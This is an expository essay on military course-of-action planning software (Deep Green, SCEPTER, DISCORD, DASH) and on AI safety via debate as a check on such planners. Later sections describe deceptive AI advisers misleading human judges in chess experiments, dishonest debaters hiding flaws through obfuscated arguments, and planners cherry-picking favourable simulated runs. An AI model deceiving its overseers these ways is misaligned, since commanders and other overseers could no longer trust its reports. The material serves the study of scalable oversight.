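The Defense Department's 2024 instruction on simulations addresses one of the old complaints. It requires agencies to compare a simulation with its referent, so agreement with the previous model should no longer be enough. Davis and Blumenthal would probably have been wary of relying on the instruction. They doubted that "validation" was the right word for models of war because it suggests more certainty than the subject allows. They wanted the office that sponsors a study to judge whether a model suits the study, and they wanted researchers to build rival models and publish the disagreements.

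Validation is slow even where measurements are plentiful. The F-35 fighter needed a simulator for its final tests because the Pentagon could not reproduce a dense network of modern air defences on a test range. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported years of delay while engineers worked to make the simulator match the real aircraft. Pilots completed the simulated missions only in 2023. Those engineers could compare their simulator with thousands of flights, while the battalion's analysts would have only a few historical rear guards, fought with other weapons against other enemies.

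History also records the result of only one choice for each of those battles. Analysts can compare armies that left a rear guard with armies that did not, but commanders tend to leave one when they are already in trouble, so the two groups differ from the start. Exercises allow a better comparison because the army can try both choices from the same situation with the same units, although nobody in an exercise faces death.

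The army can still make the accreditation more specific. It could list among the intended uses the comparison between holding a town and withdrawing from it. It could also require the contractor to state the range of strengths, delays and thresholds over which analysts have checked that extra troops never hurt the side that has them. If the battalion's situation falls outside that range, the staff will know before reading the 71% figure that nobody has tested the simulator for this decision.

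## Military planning programmes from Deep Green to DISCORD

A staff with a well-tested simulator would still have to fit it into what US Army doctrine calls wargaming a course of action, which officers now carry out largely by discussion. They work through action, reaction and counteraction, and produce a displayed line by hand.

The action is to leave the battalion in the town. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy commander, reacts by storming the town with two regiments. The operations officer might answer with artillery fire from across the river. The group estimates the losses and the time gained, enters them in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each period, and moves on to the next event.

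Doctrine distinguishes the enemy's most likely course of action from his most dangerous one. The most likely course corresponds to a forecast of the enemy's replies and the most dangerous to minimax, so a commander who has both knows whether he is looking at a likely reply or a worst-case one. He can also ask the officers what else they considered. But they rarely have time to play out more than a few lines, and the result depends on how experienced and how tired they are. It also depends on how the intelligence officer plays the enemy, because almost any sacrifice will look sound against a timid one.

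### When no single line is best

Both chess players see the whole board, but the enemy division cannot see into the town, so the brigade can bluff. Suppose it could leave one company there with dummy guns and false radio traffic instead of the battalion. The enemy can either spend days preparing a full attack or rush the town with the first troops to arrive. These are invented chances of holding the river line:

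| | Enemy prepares a full attack | Enemy rushes the town |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion in the town | 71% | 87% |
| Company with dummy guns | 79% | 47% |

The bluff works well against a cautious enemy because the brigade gains time and keeps most of the battalion for the river. Ordinary minimax search would reject it because the simulated enemy knows the brigade's move before he replies. He therefore always rushes the company, and the bluff scores 47%.

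The brigade does best by choosing at random whether to leave the battalion. If it leaves the battalion with probability *p*, its chance of holding the river is 79 − 8*p* percent against a full attack and 47 + 40*p* percent against a rush. These chances are equal at *p* = 2/3, which gives the brigade about 74% whatever the enemy does. If the brigade always left the battalion, an enemy who knew this could reduce that chance to 71% with a full attack. Because the best plan is random, a single line can show only one of the choices it might produce.

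A paired comparison can mislead here even if every number in it is right. The enemy's best strategy is also to choose at random, making a full attack five times in six. Against that strategy, the brigade's chance of success is about 74% whether it leaves the battalion or the company, so the display would show no gain from losing the battalion. A commander might then decide always to leave the company and save hundreds of soldiers. If the enemy learned of this habit, it would make a full attack on the town every time, and the brigade's chance would fall to 47%.

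To justify the sacrifice, the planner would have to display the probabilities as well as the moves. The staff should also check what information the simulated enemy has when it chooses its reply. If that information includes which force is in the town, the planner's analysis leaves out bluffing.

### Deep Green's graph of futures

DARPA's Deep Green programme, which began in 2008, aimed to show commanders many possible futures instead of one line. Its manager, Army colonel John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. He describes the system in *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications. A commander draws a plan on a screen and explains it aloud, and a component called Commander's Associate turns the sketch into a course of action. A second component,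 Blitzkrieg, simulates combinations of the options open to each side. Crystal Ball then compares the simulated futures with reports from the actual operation.

In Deep Green, people were to supply most of the options. According to the programme's solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, leaders in the field generally did not want machine-generated courses of action. DARPA planned only modest work on generating them, at first by having the computer vary human ideas. A sacrifice would therefore usually have come from the commander or his staff, and the software would have explored its consequences.

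Surdu complained that most combat models favour middling outcomes. Blitzkrieg was supposed to produce qualitatively different futures. When two forces meet, one may collapse quickly, one may break off and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both may withdraw with heavy losses. Separating futures in this way would help in the battalion example. If the town falls on day 1 in half the runs and on day 5 in the other half, the average is day 3, although the town never falls on that day. A line built on the average would show the brigade digging in undisturbed for three days, which happens in only half the runs.

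The number of possible futures grows quickly. In its first phase, Deep Green was to handle three options for each side, which make nine combinations. If each combination can end in three ways, there are 27 futures before anyone makes a second decision. Deep Green was to return its analysis in under 30 minutes in the first phase, with a target of three minutes by the end of the third.

Crystal Ball was meant to estimate each future's likelihood, value and flexibility, drop futures that had become very unlikely, and prompt the commander for new options in those that had become more likely. The flexibility estimate could show a disadvantage of the sacrifice that isn't reflected in the 71%, because a brigade that has lost a battalion has fewer ways to respond to a surprise.

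Updating the likelihoods can also create false confidence. Suppose the graph contains three futures, equally likely at first, and scouts report enemy boats upstream. The report had a probability of 4% in one future and 1% in each of the others. The first future's likelihood rises from 33% to 67%, although the report was unlikely in that future too. The commander also needs to know that the report had an average probability of only 2% across the graph, which suggests that the actual future may not be in the graph.

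Engineers at the University of Southern California worked on this kind of warning in a war game. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) describes a system in which the user enters the plans and starts the game, and the software produces new graphs at fixed intervals. The software looks for threats comparable to check in chess, early enough for the commander to respond. The project's report called the look-ahead "very efficient", which refers to its speed, not the accuracy of its warnings.

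Deep Green's best-documented results concern sketching. In a 2008 test with 172 military symbols, the best sketch recognizer identified 73% correctly on its first attempt, and the next best 57%. When users could speak as well as draw, accuracy rose to 96%. In 2013, 12 experienced soldiers placed units and markings on a map 235% faster with the tool developed from this work than with their usual command software. Army and Marine Corps organizations have since adopted it, partly for planning exercises.

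These tests show that a commander can get a plan into the computer quickly, but not whether the computer predicts the plan's results correctly. Surdu had named a more relevant measure, whether the warnings came early enough to make a commander and staff more effective than without the system. Analysts would also need to know how often futures given a likelihood of, say, 70% came true.

### SCEPTER's fast models

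DARPA's SCEPTER programme set out to have computers generate plans. The programme's manager, Aaron Kofford, explains in Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* that the "Engine" in its full name refers to chess engines, which can advise human players as well as beat them. In 2023 he called the programme "a pretty crazy idea" and said DARPA was still finding out whether it could work.

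Nobody can list everything a brigade might do the way a chess engine can list every legal move, so SCEPTER relies on experts to narrow the options before the search begins. Three contractors tried different ways of doing this. Charles River Analytics combined experts' rules of thumb with rules that a program learns from data.

Parallax Advanced Research asked experts to draw scenarios as flowcharts, in which each event leads to a few plausible next events. The user marks situations as good or bad, and a program repeatedly explores the paths to find the best ones. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one scenario with almost a thousand events. Because a person named every event, an officer can read any path through such a chart, which he could not do with MuZero's internal codes. But the program can't find an enemy reply that nobody drew.

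BAE Systems (2023) announced that it had received $8.3 million for the first phase. Its researchers run existing military simulators many times and use the data to build a simplified model that runs much faster. Marco Pravia, a scientist at the company, acknowledges that human experts have to judge which details the simplified model can safely omit.

DARPA gives speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time for scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated agents. At those speeds, one rollout of the ten-day river defence would take between 9 and 86 seconds. Each percentage in the battalion's table comes from 1,000 rollouts, which would take one computer a day at the lower speed, or about two and a half hours at the higher one, if it ran them one after another. Doing the same for 1,000 candidate plans would take at least 100 days, so the planner must either use many computers or run most plans far fewer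 times.

Some of DARPA's methods for simplifying a scenario could remove the reason for a sacrifice. One method lets agents affect only other agents nearby. The battalion's stand benefits soldiers digging on the far side of the river, so a model with this restriction could include the battalion's losses without that benefit. Another method replaces complicated relationships with linear ones. In such a model, a river line that is 90% complete might have 90% of its full value, even though the enemy could drive through the gap.

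The staff can test for this by running each column of the battalion's table in both the fast model and the detailed one. If the sacrifice gains 26 percentage points in the fast model but only 10 in the detailed one, the simplification accounts for the other 16.

SCEPTER's final check in trusted simulators can also catch such errors, and it partly protects against their selection. But a fast model derived from a simulator, like BAE's, will probably share any errors in that simulator.

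The commander would see only a few courses of action, because people cannot review many. DARPA therefore also wants automatic measures of a plan's quality. If these measures penalize early losses, an unusual but sound sacrifice might never reach the commander. Someone should therefore examine a sample of the rejected plans too.

Kofford said that DARPA would judge the results by asking military planners whether they found them useful. Planners could notice an impossible timetable, but the motorway experiments showed that people also like displays that do not improve their judgement. DARPA's public description of SCEPTER gives the speeds but not the share of promising plans that failed in the trusted simulators. If nine out of ten failed, a commander would have good reason to be suspicious of a plan that passed.

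### DISCORD's portfolio of strategies

On 15 May 2026, DARPA invited proposals for a system that would give the commander several strategies to choose from. DARPA's *DISCORD* describes a "tactics engine" that takes in live sensor data, runs detailed simulations and produces "a portfolio of diverse strategies" instead of a single best solution. In the official notice, DARPA also asks for explainable results that commanders can validate.

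Proposals were due on 9 July. The work is planned as two 12-month phases, so the first is unlikely to end before the second half of 2027. DARPA treats the work as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The public notice does not define diversity or explain how a commander would validate a strategy.

A portfolio could make the comparison claim easier to check by showing the commander serious alternatives from the start. For the battalion, these alternatives would have to include the best plan that avoids the loss, not just near-copies of the plan that accepts it.

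DARPA also hopes that commanders with a range of strategies will be harder to predict, but the bluff with the dummy guns shows that unpredictability alone is not enough. If commanders saw both options without their probabilities and chose each half the time, an enemy who rushed the town would hold them to 67%, less than the 71% they could secure by always leaving the battalion. The portfolio should therefore state how often to use each strategy whenever the score depends on being unpredictable.

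Continuous adaptation creates a problem for the record claim. If the software revises its prediction every hour, the latest display will always roughly match the latest reports, even if the original plan was badly wrong. The staff should save the line, the percentages and the alternatives that the commander saw when he approved the sacrifice, and compare events with that copy.

### Plans in seconds and reasons in prose

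The US Air Force has tested AI-generated courses of action in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. After the second experiment, in 2025, the Air Force reported that software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with a similar error rate. If the error rates are equal, the software also produces about 30 times as many faulty options that someone has to find.

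The Air Force reported that in a later experiment, 97% of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it uses the best of several programs. More importantly, a viable plan is not necessarily a good one. Leaving the battalion in the town and withdrawing it could both count as viable, so the 97% figure does not measure how often a recommended sacrifice is right.

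Some newer tools use language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works for the US government, describes adding them to AFSIM, a widely used military simulation framework, to make wargames more efficient. A language model can also recommend a plan and write a convincing justification for it.

Such a page might contain the same five steps as the battalion's displayed line, including the 71%, but it would be different evidence. An engineer can use the saved tree from a search to trace how the 71% arose and which replies the search considered. A language model can write "71%" without running any simulations, and it can write that withdrawal is worse without working out how a withdrawal would go. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is worth keeping because it may influence the answer,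 but it can omit influences that mattered more.

Engineers can test whether a model's written reason affected its recommendation by changing the fact the reason relies on. Suppose the model writes that the battalion must stay because the reserve brigade needs three days to arrive. The engineers change three days to one and run each version several times, because the answers can vary. If the model recommends staying in nine out of ten answers for both versions, the arrival time probably did not determine the recommendation.

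If the model is connected to a simulator, analysts can also run the recommended plan and its foil and obtain percentages from actual rollouts. These would help to justify the plan, but they would not explain why the model recommended it, because the simulation came afterwards. If the model only proposed plans and a search chose among them, the saved search would record the choice, but it would not show why the model failed to propose some other plan.

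### Checking a sacrifice while it happens

Once an operation begins, a commander can compare the displayed line with events, as Deep Green was meant to do. The predicted loss of 500 soldiers, the most dramatic event in the battalion's line, is of little use for checking whether the plan is working, because two regiments will probably take the town by the evening of day 3 whether or not the battalion's stand saves the river line. An automatic alarm that only counted losses would therefore go off even if the plan were working.

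An event is informative if it is more likely under a sound plan than under an unsound one. Bayes' rule states by how much:

odds after the event = odds before × P(event if sound) / P(event if unsound)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the commander gives the plan a 60% chance of being sound, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He expects a particular enemy move with 80% probability if the plan is sound and 40% if it is not. If the enemy makes the move, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the enemy does not, the odds are multiplied by 20/60 and fall to 0.5 to 1, or 33%. The staff could prepare a list of such checkpoints.

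| Expected event | If the plan is sound | If it is unsound | Odds multiplied by, if it happens | Odds multiplied by, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: two regiments turn to attack the town | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Day 2: the trenches are half finished | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Day 3: the town has fallen by evening | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Day 4: only one enemy regiment is fit to attack | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.38 |

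If everything happens as expected, the chance that the plan is sound rises from 60% to 75% on day 1 and 82% on day 2, stays there on day 3, and reaches 94% on day 4. Multiplying the factors assumes that the events are independent, given whether the plan is sound. A report that two regiments are attacking and another that the road to the river is quiet may reflect the same enemy decision, in which case the staff should count them only once. The timing of an event can also be informative when the event itself is not. For example, if the town falls on day 1, the brigade has lost the time it was counting on.

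The planner can estimate the probabilities for a sound plan by counting how often each event occurs in its rollouts. It can't use the same rollouts for an unsound plan, because they rest on the assumption that its simulator is right. The figures for an unsound plan matter just as much, and have to come from another simulator, past operations or officers who think the plan will fail. If the two regiments would attack the town 70% of the time even under an unsound plan, the attack would raise the odds that the plan is sound by a factor of only 1.14.

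An enemy who drives round the town has made a mistake according to the planner's scores, which give the defender 78% in that case instead of 71%. But the commander should be cautious, because a competent enemy who avoids the move that the planner scores as best for him may have information that the planner lacks. That is why the unexpected move lowers the odds.

Most of this evidence arrives too late for the battalion. The strongest item comes on day 4, after the town has fallen. Even the day 1 news comes after the brigade has destroyed the bridges, so the battalion can no longer drive back across the river. The brigade could keep one bridge standing until the evening of day 1. To estimate the value of doing so, suppose that an unsound plan gives only a 15% chance of holding the river, and that withdrawing that evening gives a 43% chance, slightly less than the 45% for withdrawing on the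 first night.

Without the bridge, leaving the battalion gives an overall chance of holding the river of about 49%. With it, the commander can withdraw the battalion if the two regiments do not turn towards the town, which happens in 36 cases out of 100. This raises the overall chance by about 3.4 points, to 52%, and saves most of the battalion in those 36 cases. But the enemy might capture the bridge. If that risk lowered the chance of holding the river by 4 points, the bridge would on balance lower it by a little more than half a point. The commander would then have to decide on the first night whether the soldiers the bridge might save were worth that reduction.

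## Letting an opponent challenge the displayed line

Most checkpoints come too late for the battalion, so a commander needs criticism of the plan before he approves it. A second program could supply some. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue before a human judge about a question the judge could not answer alone. The paper proposes using the judge's verdicts mainly to train the systems, but a staff could use the same procedure to review a single plan.

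### One branch, chosen by an opponent

In the proposed game, both systems state an answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum, and the winner is the system that the judge decides gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures, because each side raises only the point most likely to decide the debate. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

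The same idea works in Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but a second copy can play the best countermove it finds, and the two can continue to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score.

A planner that displays its own line chooses both its moves and the enemy's. The line shows that the plan works against one reply, whereas a sound plan has to work against all of them. In symbols, the commander wants to know whether

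∃*x* ∀*y* H(*x*, *y*)

which means that there is a plan *x* such that, for every enemy reply *y*, the judge H finds the result acceptable. He cannot examine every *y*. If an opponent that gains only by defeating the plan picks *y*, however, he can learn a good deal from a single one.

Bayes' rule shows how much surviving the challenge should raise the commander's confidence in the plan. Suppose, as before, that the commander gives the plan a 60% chance of being sound, and that a sound plan always survives the challenge. The other figures are invented.

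| Who picks the branch | Chance that an unsound plan survives | Chance that a surviving plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The planner, which avoids the flaw | 100% | 60% |
| A random draw, with the flaw in 1 branch out of 100 | 99% | 60% |
| A challenger that finds 20% of flaws | 80% | 65% |
| A challenger that finds 80% of flaws | 20% | 88% |

All four displays could contain the same moves, but the last is better evidence because a capable opponent looked for a reply that would leave the planner worse off and didn't find one.

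In their theoretical argument, Irving and colleagues assume that both sides play as well as possible and that the judge can assess the final statement correctly. A judge who can do only short calculations could then settle questions as hard as who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both players play perfectly. They call this an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough.

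The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge instead of a human. Two other programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the opponent could leave its claim open. A staff should therefore save the planner's line before the challenge begins, so that the planner can't quietly replace a step that becomes hard to defend.

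### Two rounds over the battalion

Suppose the brigade asks a second planner to refute the recommendation to leave the battalion in the town. The challenger earns one point for each percentage point it takes off the displayed 26-point advantage, and the first planner loses the same amount. In the first round, the challenger picks an enemy reply, and in the second, it proposes a plan that avoids the sacrifice. The new figures below are also invented.

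| Round | Side | Statement | Chance of holding the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The battalion stays in the town | 71% |
| 1 | Challenger | The third enemy regiment does not wait for the road but crosses upstream by boat on the first night | 38% |
| 1 | Planner | A battalion from the river line marches 16 km and blocks the crossing | 66% |
| 2 | Challenger | One company stays in the town and mines the road | 63% |
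| 2 | Planner | The enemy clears the mines overnight | 54% |
| 2 | Challenger | Guns across the river shell the clearing teams | 61% |

The first round depends on whether the blocking battalion can arrive before dawn. Scouts would report the boats by midnight, and the battalion covered 4 km an hour in the dark the night before, so it would arrive at about four in the morning. The operations officer rules for the planner. The second round depends on whether the guns can reach the road. The artillery officer measures the distance on the map as 13 km. The guns have a range of 17 km, so he rules for the challenger.

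Leaving the battalion now scores 66% and leaving one company 61%, so the advantage has shrunk from 26 points to 5. If the company plan loses 170 soldiers by day 4, leaving the battalion loses 330 more, or 66 for each percentage point gained, compared with about 15 in the original display. The planner may still be right that leaving the battalion gives the better chance, but the commander now has to weigh a much smaller gain against the extra losses.

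The officers settled both disputes with a march rate and a map. They did not have to understand the search or read its tree, which could contain millions of situations. But they could not check the six percentages, which all came from the simulator.

### Chess players with lying advisers

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of whether a weaker player can use advice from stronger players when some of them want him to lose. The player, Alex, faced a chess program and discussed his moves in a group chat with three advisers. Only Zane was honest, and Alex did not know which adviser was the honest one. Zane estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900 on the US scale, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600 and the program's at 1200 to 1300. The game took two and a half hours.

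Alex won, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves and did little to test the advisers. The liars also helped him by accident. On move 21, one of them invented a danger to the queen to talk Alex out of what all three advisers thought was the best move. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real.

On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach an endgame he thought was winning. Everyone found such a sacrifice suspicious, and Alex played something else. Zane later wondered whether he should have avoided recommending suspicious-looking moves, even when he believed they were right. A challenge procedure could have the same effect on a military planner. If judges tend to treat a planned loss as sabotage, a planner rewarded for convincing them will learn to propose fewer sacrifices, including sound ones.

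A beginner played the second game with three stronger advisers, two of them again dishonest, and lost. On move 22 the group was short of time, and he captured a rook on the advice of one of the liars. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, and the opponent replied by capturing the beginner's queen. That single reply refuted the rook capture, but the beginner had moved before he understood it.

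Zane organized only these two games. One win in two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and nobody played the same games without advisers as a comparison. The opponent in the first game also gave away pawns for no reason.

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, came closer to testing a challenge to a displayed line. He played two AI advisers, at least one of them deceptive, and let readers question both about a chess position. A reader rated about 1450 questioned them carefully and decided with 75% confidence to trust the deceptive one. The move it recommended, pawn to h4, turned a two-pawn advantage into a two-pawn disadvantage.

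The deceptive adviser had shown the decisive reply, Black's capture of a pawn on g4. The displayed line ended after White won a rook for a lesser piece. The reader took this gain as proof that Black's capture failed, and spent his questions on other replies. But Black stood better in the final position, and the reader could not see why even after checking with an engine. He misjudged Black's apparent sacrifice of the rook because he could not assess that position. The honest adviser had even remarked, about a nearly identical line, that White would win material but stand slightly worse.

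Willis also published a written debate about another position. Of the five readers who answered, three picked the weaker move, including one rated 2100. One of the three had first preferred the better move but switched because he could not follow the long line its defender gave. Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in strength for a good test.

### Judges who heard both sides

Larger experiments use written questions. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, much as a planner argues for its own line. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), 507 human participants across five experiments judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments.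 Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, using at most 100 words per turn.

| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, scientific claims, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, scientific claims, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
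| GPT-5.2, scientific claims, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, scientific claims, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

In both studies, people improved when they heard both sides, but not when they heard only one adviser. The size of the improvement is less reassuring, since 57.6% is not far above chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). Results were mixed when weaker language models acted as judges, so an army that replaced its officers with such a model to save time could get worse rulings.

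A more capable adviser can lead judges to worse decisions when nobody opposes it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work in which many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

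These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of a challenger, because the experimenters often make the single adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats an adviser that can choose its own side as a fairer baseline. A military planner normally recommends the plan it rates highest, rather than being assigned a wrong one half the time.

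Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Without such hidden information, according to the review in Carro and colleagues, debate does not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The battalion's case resembles the setting where debate helped most if the challenger can read the first planner's saved search tree, because the challenger can then show the commander a branch that the display left out.

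Asking several officers may also help. In the 2026 study, people did best with a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when panels of similar judges discussed a case, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The officers should therefore record their rulings before they talk to each other.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

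A challenger can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where, a problem researchers call an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and assert that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't tell which, and so loses the debate.

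A planner could defend its 71% in the same way, with thousands of small claims about supply, weather and morale. Past results might show that its scores run 15 points too high, but not which claims cause the error.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even when the system behaves randomly. But writing out the whole argument gives up much of the advantage of looking at only one branch.

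The 2025 proposal instead changes the challenger's task. One side, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The challenger, called the estimator, gives each a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability that it considers wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim until a person can judge the answer. The prover earns a reward only if it named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, and the amount depends on how large the error was.

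Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim into another ten in the same way, the error at the next level is about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

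This protection has a drawback for planned losses. An honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two-thirds of them do. A plan that fails if any one of ten steps fails has ρ = 10, so a 3% doubt about each step can become a 30% doubt about the plan. Many sacrifices are like this plan, because the gain comes only if the town holds, the trenches are ready and the reserve arrives.

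The procedure rejects arguments that are too fragile, even when they are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Rejecting an answer during training may do little harm, but a commander who rejects the battalion's sacrifice has to choose another plan, which may lose the river. The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, so it provides little assurance about any single decision. It is a mathematical result, not an experimental one, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

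### Copies, and too little time

Debate requires opponents of similar strength, because a much stronger planner could make false claims that the challenger cannot refute. Irving and colleagues note that using two copies of one system is an easy way to match them. But a copy of a military planner also has its blind spots. A copy of KataGo would also have judged the doomed rings safe, while an adversary trained solely to beat KataGo found the weakness.

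The army should therefore train the challenger on the planner's defeats, and could have human red teams attack the same plans. It can test the challenger by hiding known flaws in practice plans and counting how many the challenger finds. If the challenger finds only 20%, a plan that survives its attacks is little more credible than before. Even a rate of 80% applies only to the kinds of flaw that someone thought to hide.

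Time limits how far a debate can go. At the higher of the two speeds DARPA gives for SCEPTER, one computer would need more than 14 hours to produce the six scores in the battalion's debate at 1,000 rollouts each, while 100 computers would need less than 10 minutes. But the officers who judge the disputes have only one night, and they have other work to do. They could limit each side to a few statements and focus on steps that the brigade cannot reverse, such as destroying the last bridge.

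Some disputes will still be open at the deadline. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. The challenger might show, for example, that the score depends on how many boats the enemy has and that nobody will know the number before morning. The commander would then have a specific reason to keep a bridge standing, or could accept the risk knowingly.

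### When both sides use the same simulator

Suppose the simulator predicts that a battalion can hold a town for three days, but a real battalion would hold it for only one. The challenger can try thousands of enemy attacks, but the simulator will apply the same rule to each, so the town will always fall too late and the plan will appear sound. The challenger can find a bad reply or a neglected foil inside the simulator, but needs evidence from outside it to dispute its rules. Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules that decide the debate are the rules of the actual game.

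Simulator errors can also make a sound plan look bad. Suppose the challenger tries 100 enemy replies, all of which really leave the defender a 71% chance, and the simulator scores them with independent errors of 8 percentage points. The reply that looks most damaging will appear to leave the defender a chance of only 51%, about 20 points too low. This is the selection of errors in reverse, because a challenger searching for refutations tends to find replies whose damage the simulator overstates. The staff should retest a successful challenge as carefully as a successful plan.

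A challenger can use a separate simulator to dispute a rule. If that simulator predicts that the town falls on day 1, the staff can look for the point where the two simulations diverge. Irving and colleagues describe a halving method for finding a disputed step in a long simulation. The two sides compare the situation at the midpoint. If they already disagree there, they search the first half, and otherwise the second. In a 96-hour simulation, seven comparisons narrow the dispute to a single hour. The staff might find that one simulator removes 8 defenders an hour during house-to-house fighting and the other removes 20.

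Letting an opponent challenge the displayed line works only if the engineers switch off chance variation. Otherwise the planner could choose favourable chance outcomes for its displayed run, so that each hour looks plausible but the run as a whole is very unlikely. Twenty independent favourable events, each with an even chance, occur together about once in a million runs. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. The 2023 work on debate covers random systems in theory, but a staff would also want to see the distribution of outcomes over many runs.

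Comparing the simulators can identify the disputed rule, but it cannot show which simulator is right or reveal an error that both share. Records of past sieges, exercises and fresh reports from scouts are better evidence because neither planner produced them. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. Similarly, a staff could let each side request one reconnaissance flight to support its case. The challenger might send a drone to look for boats upstream.

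Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people debate whether a picture hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The threat of revealing a pixel is often enough to deter lying, because both debaters can see the picture and a liar knows which pixel would expose him. Neither planner can see the far bank of the river, so the threat of a drone flight would not deter a planner from wrongly assuming that there are no boats there. The drone has to make the flight to check that assumption.
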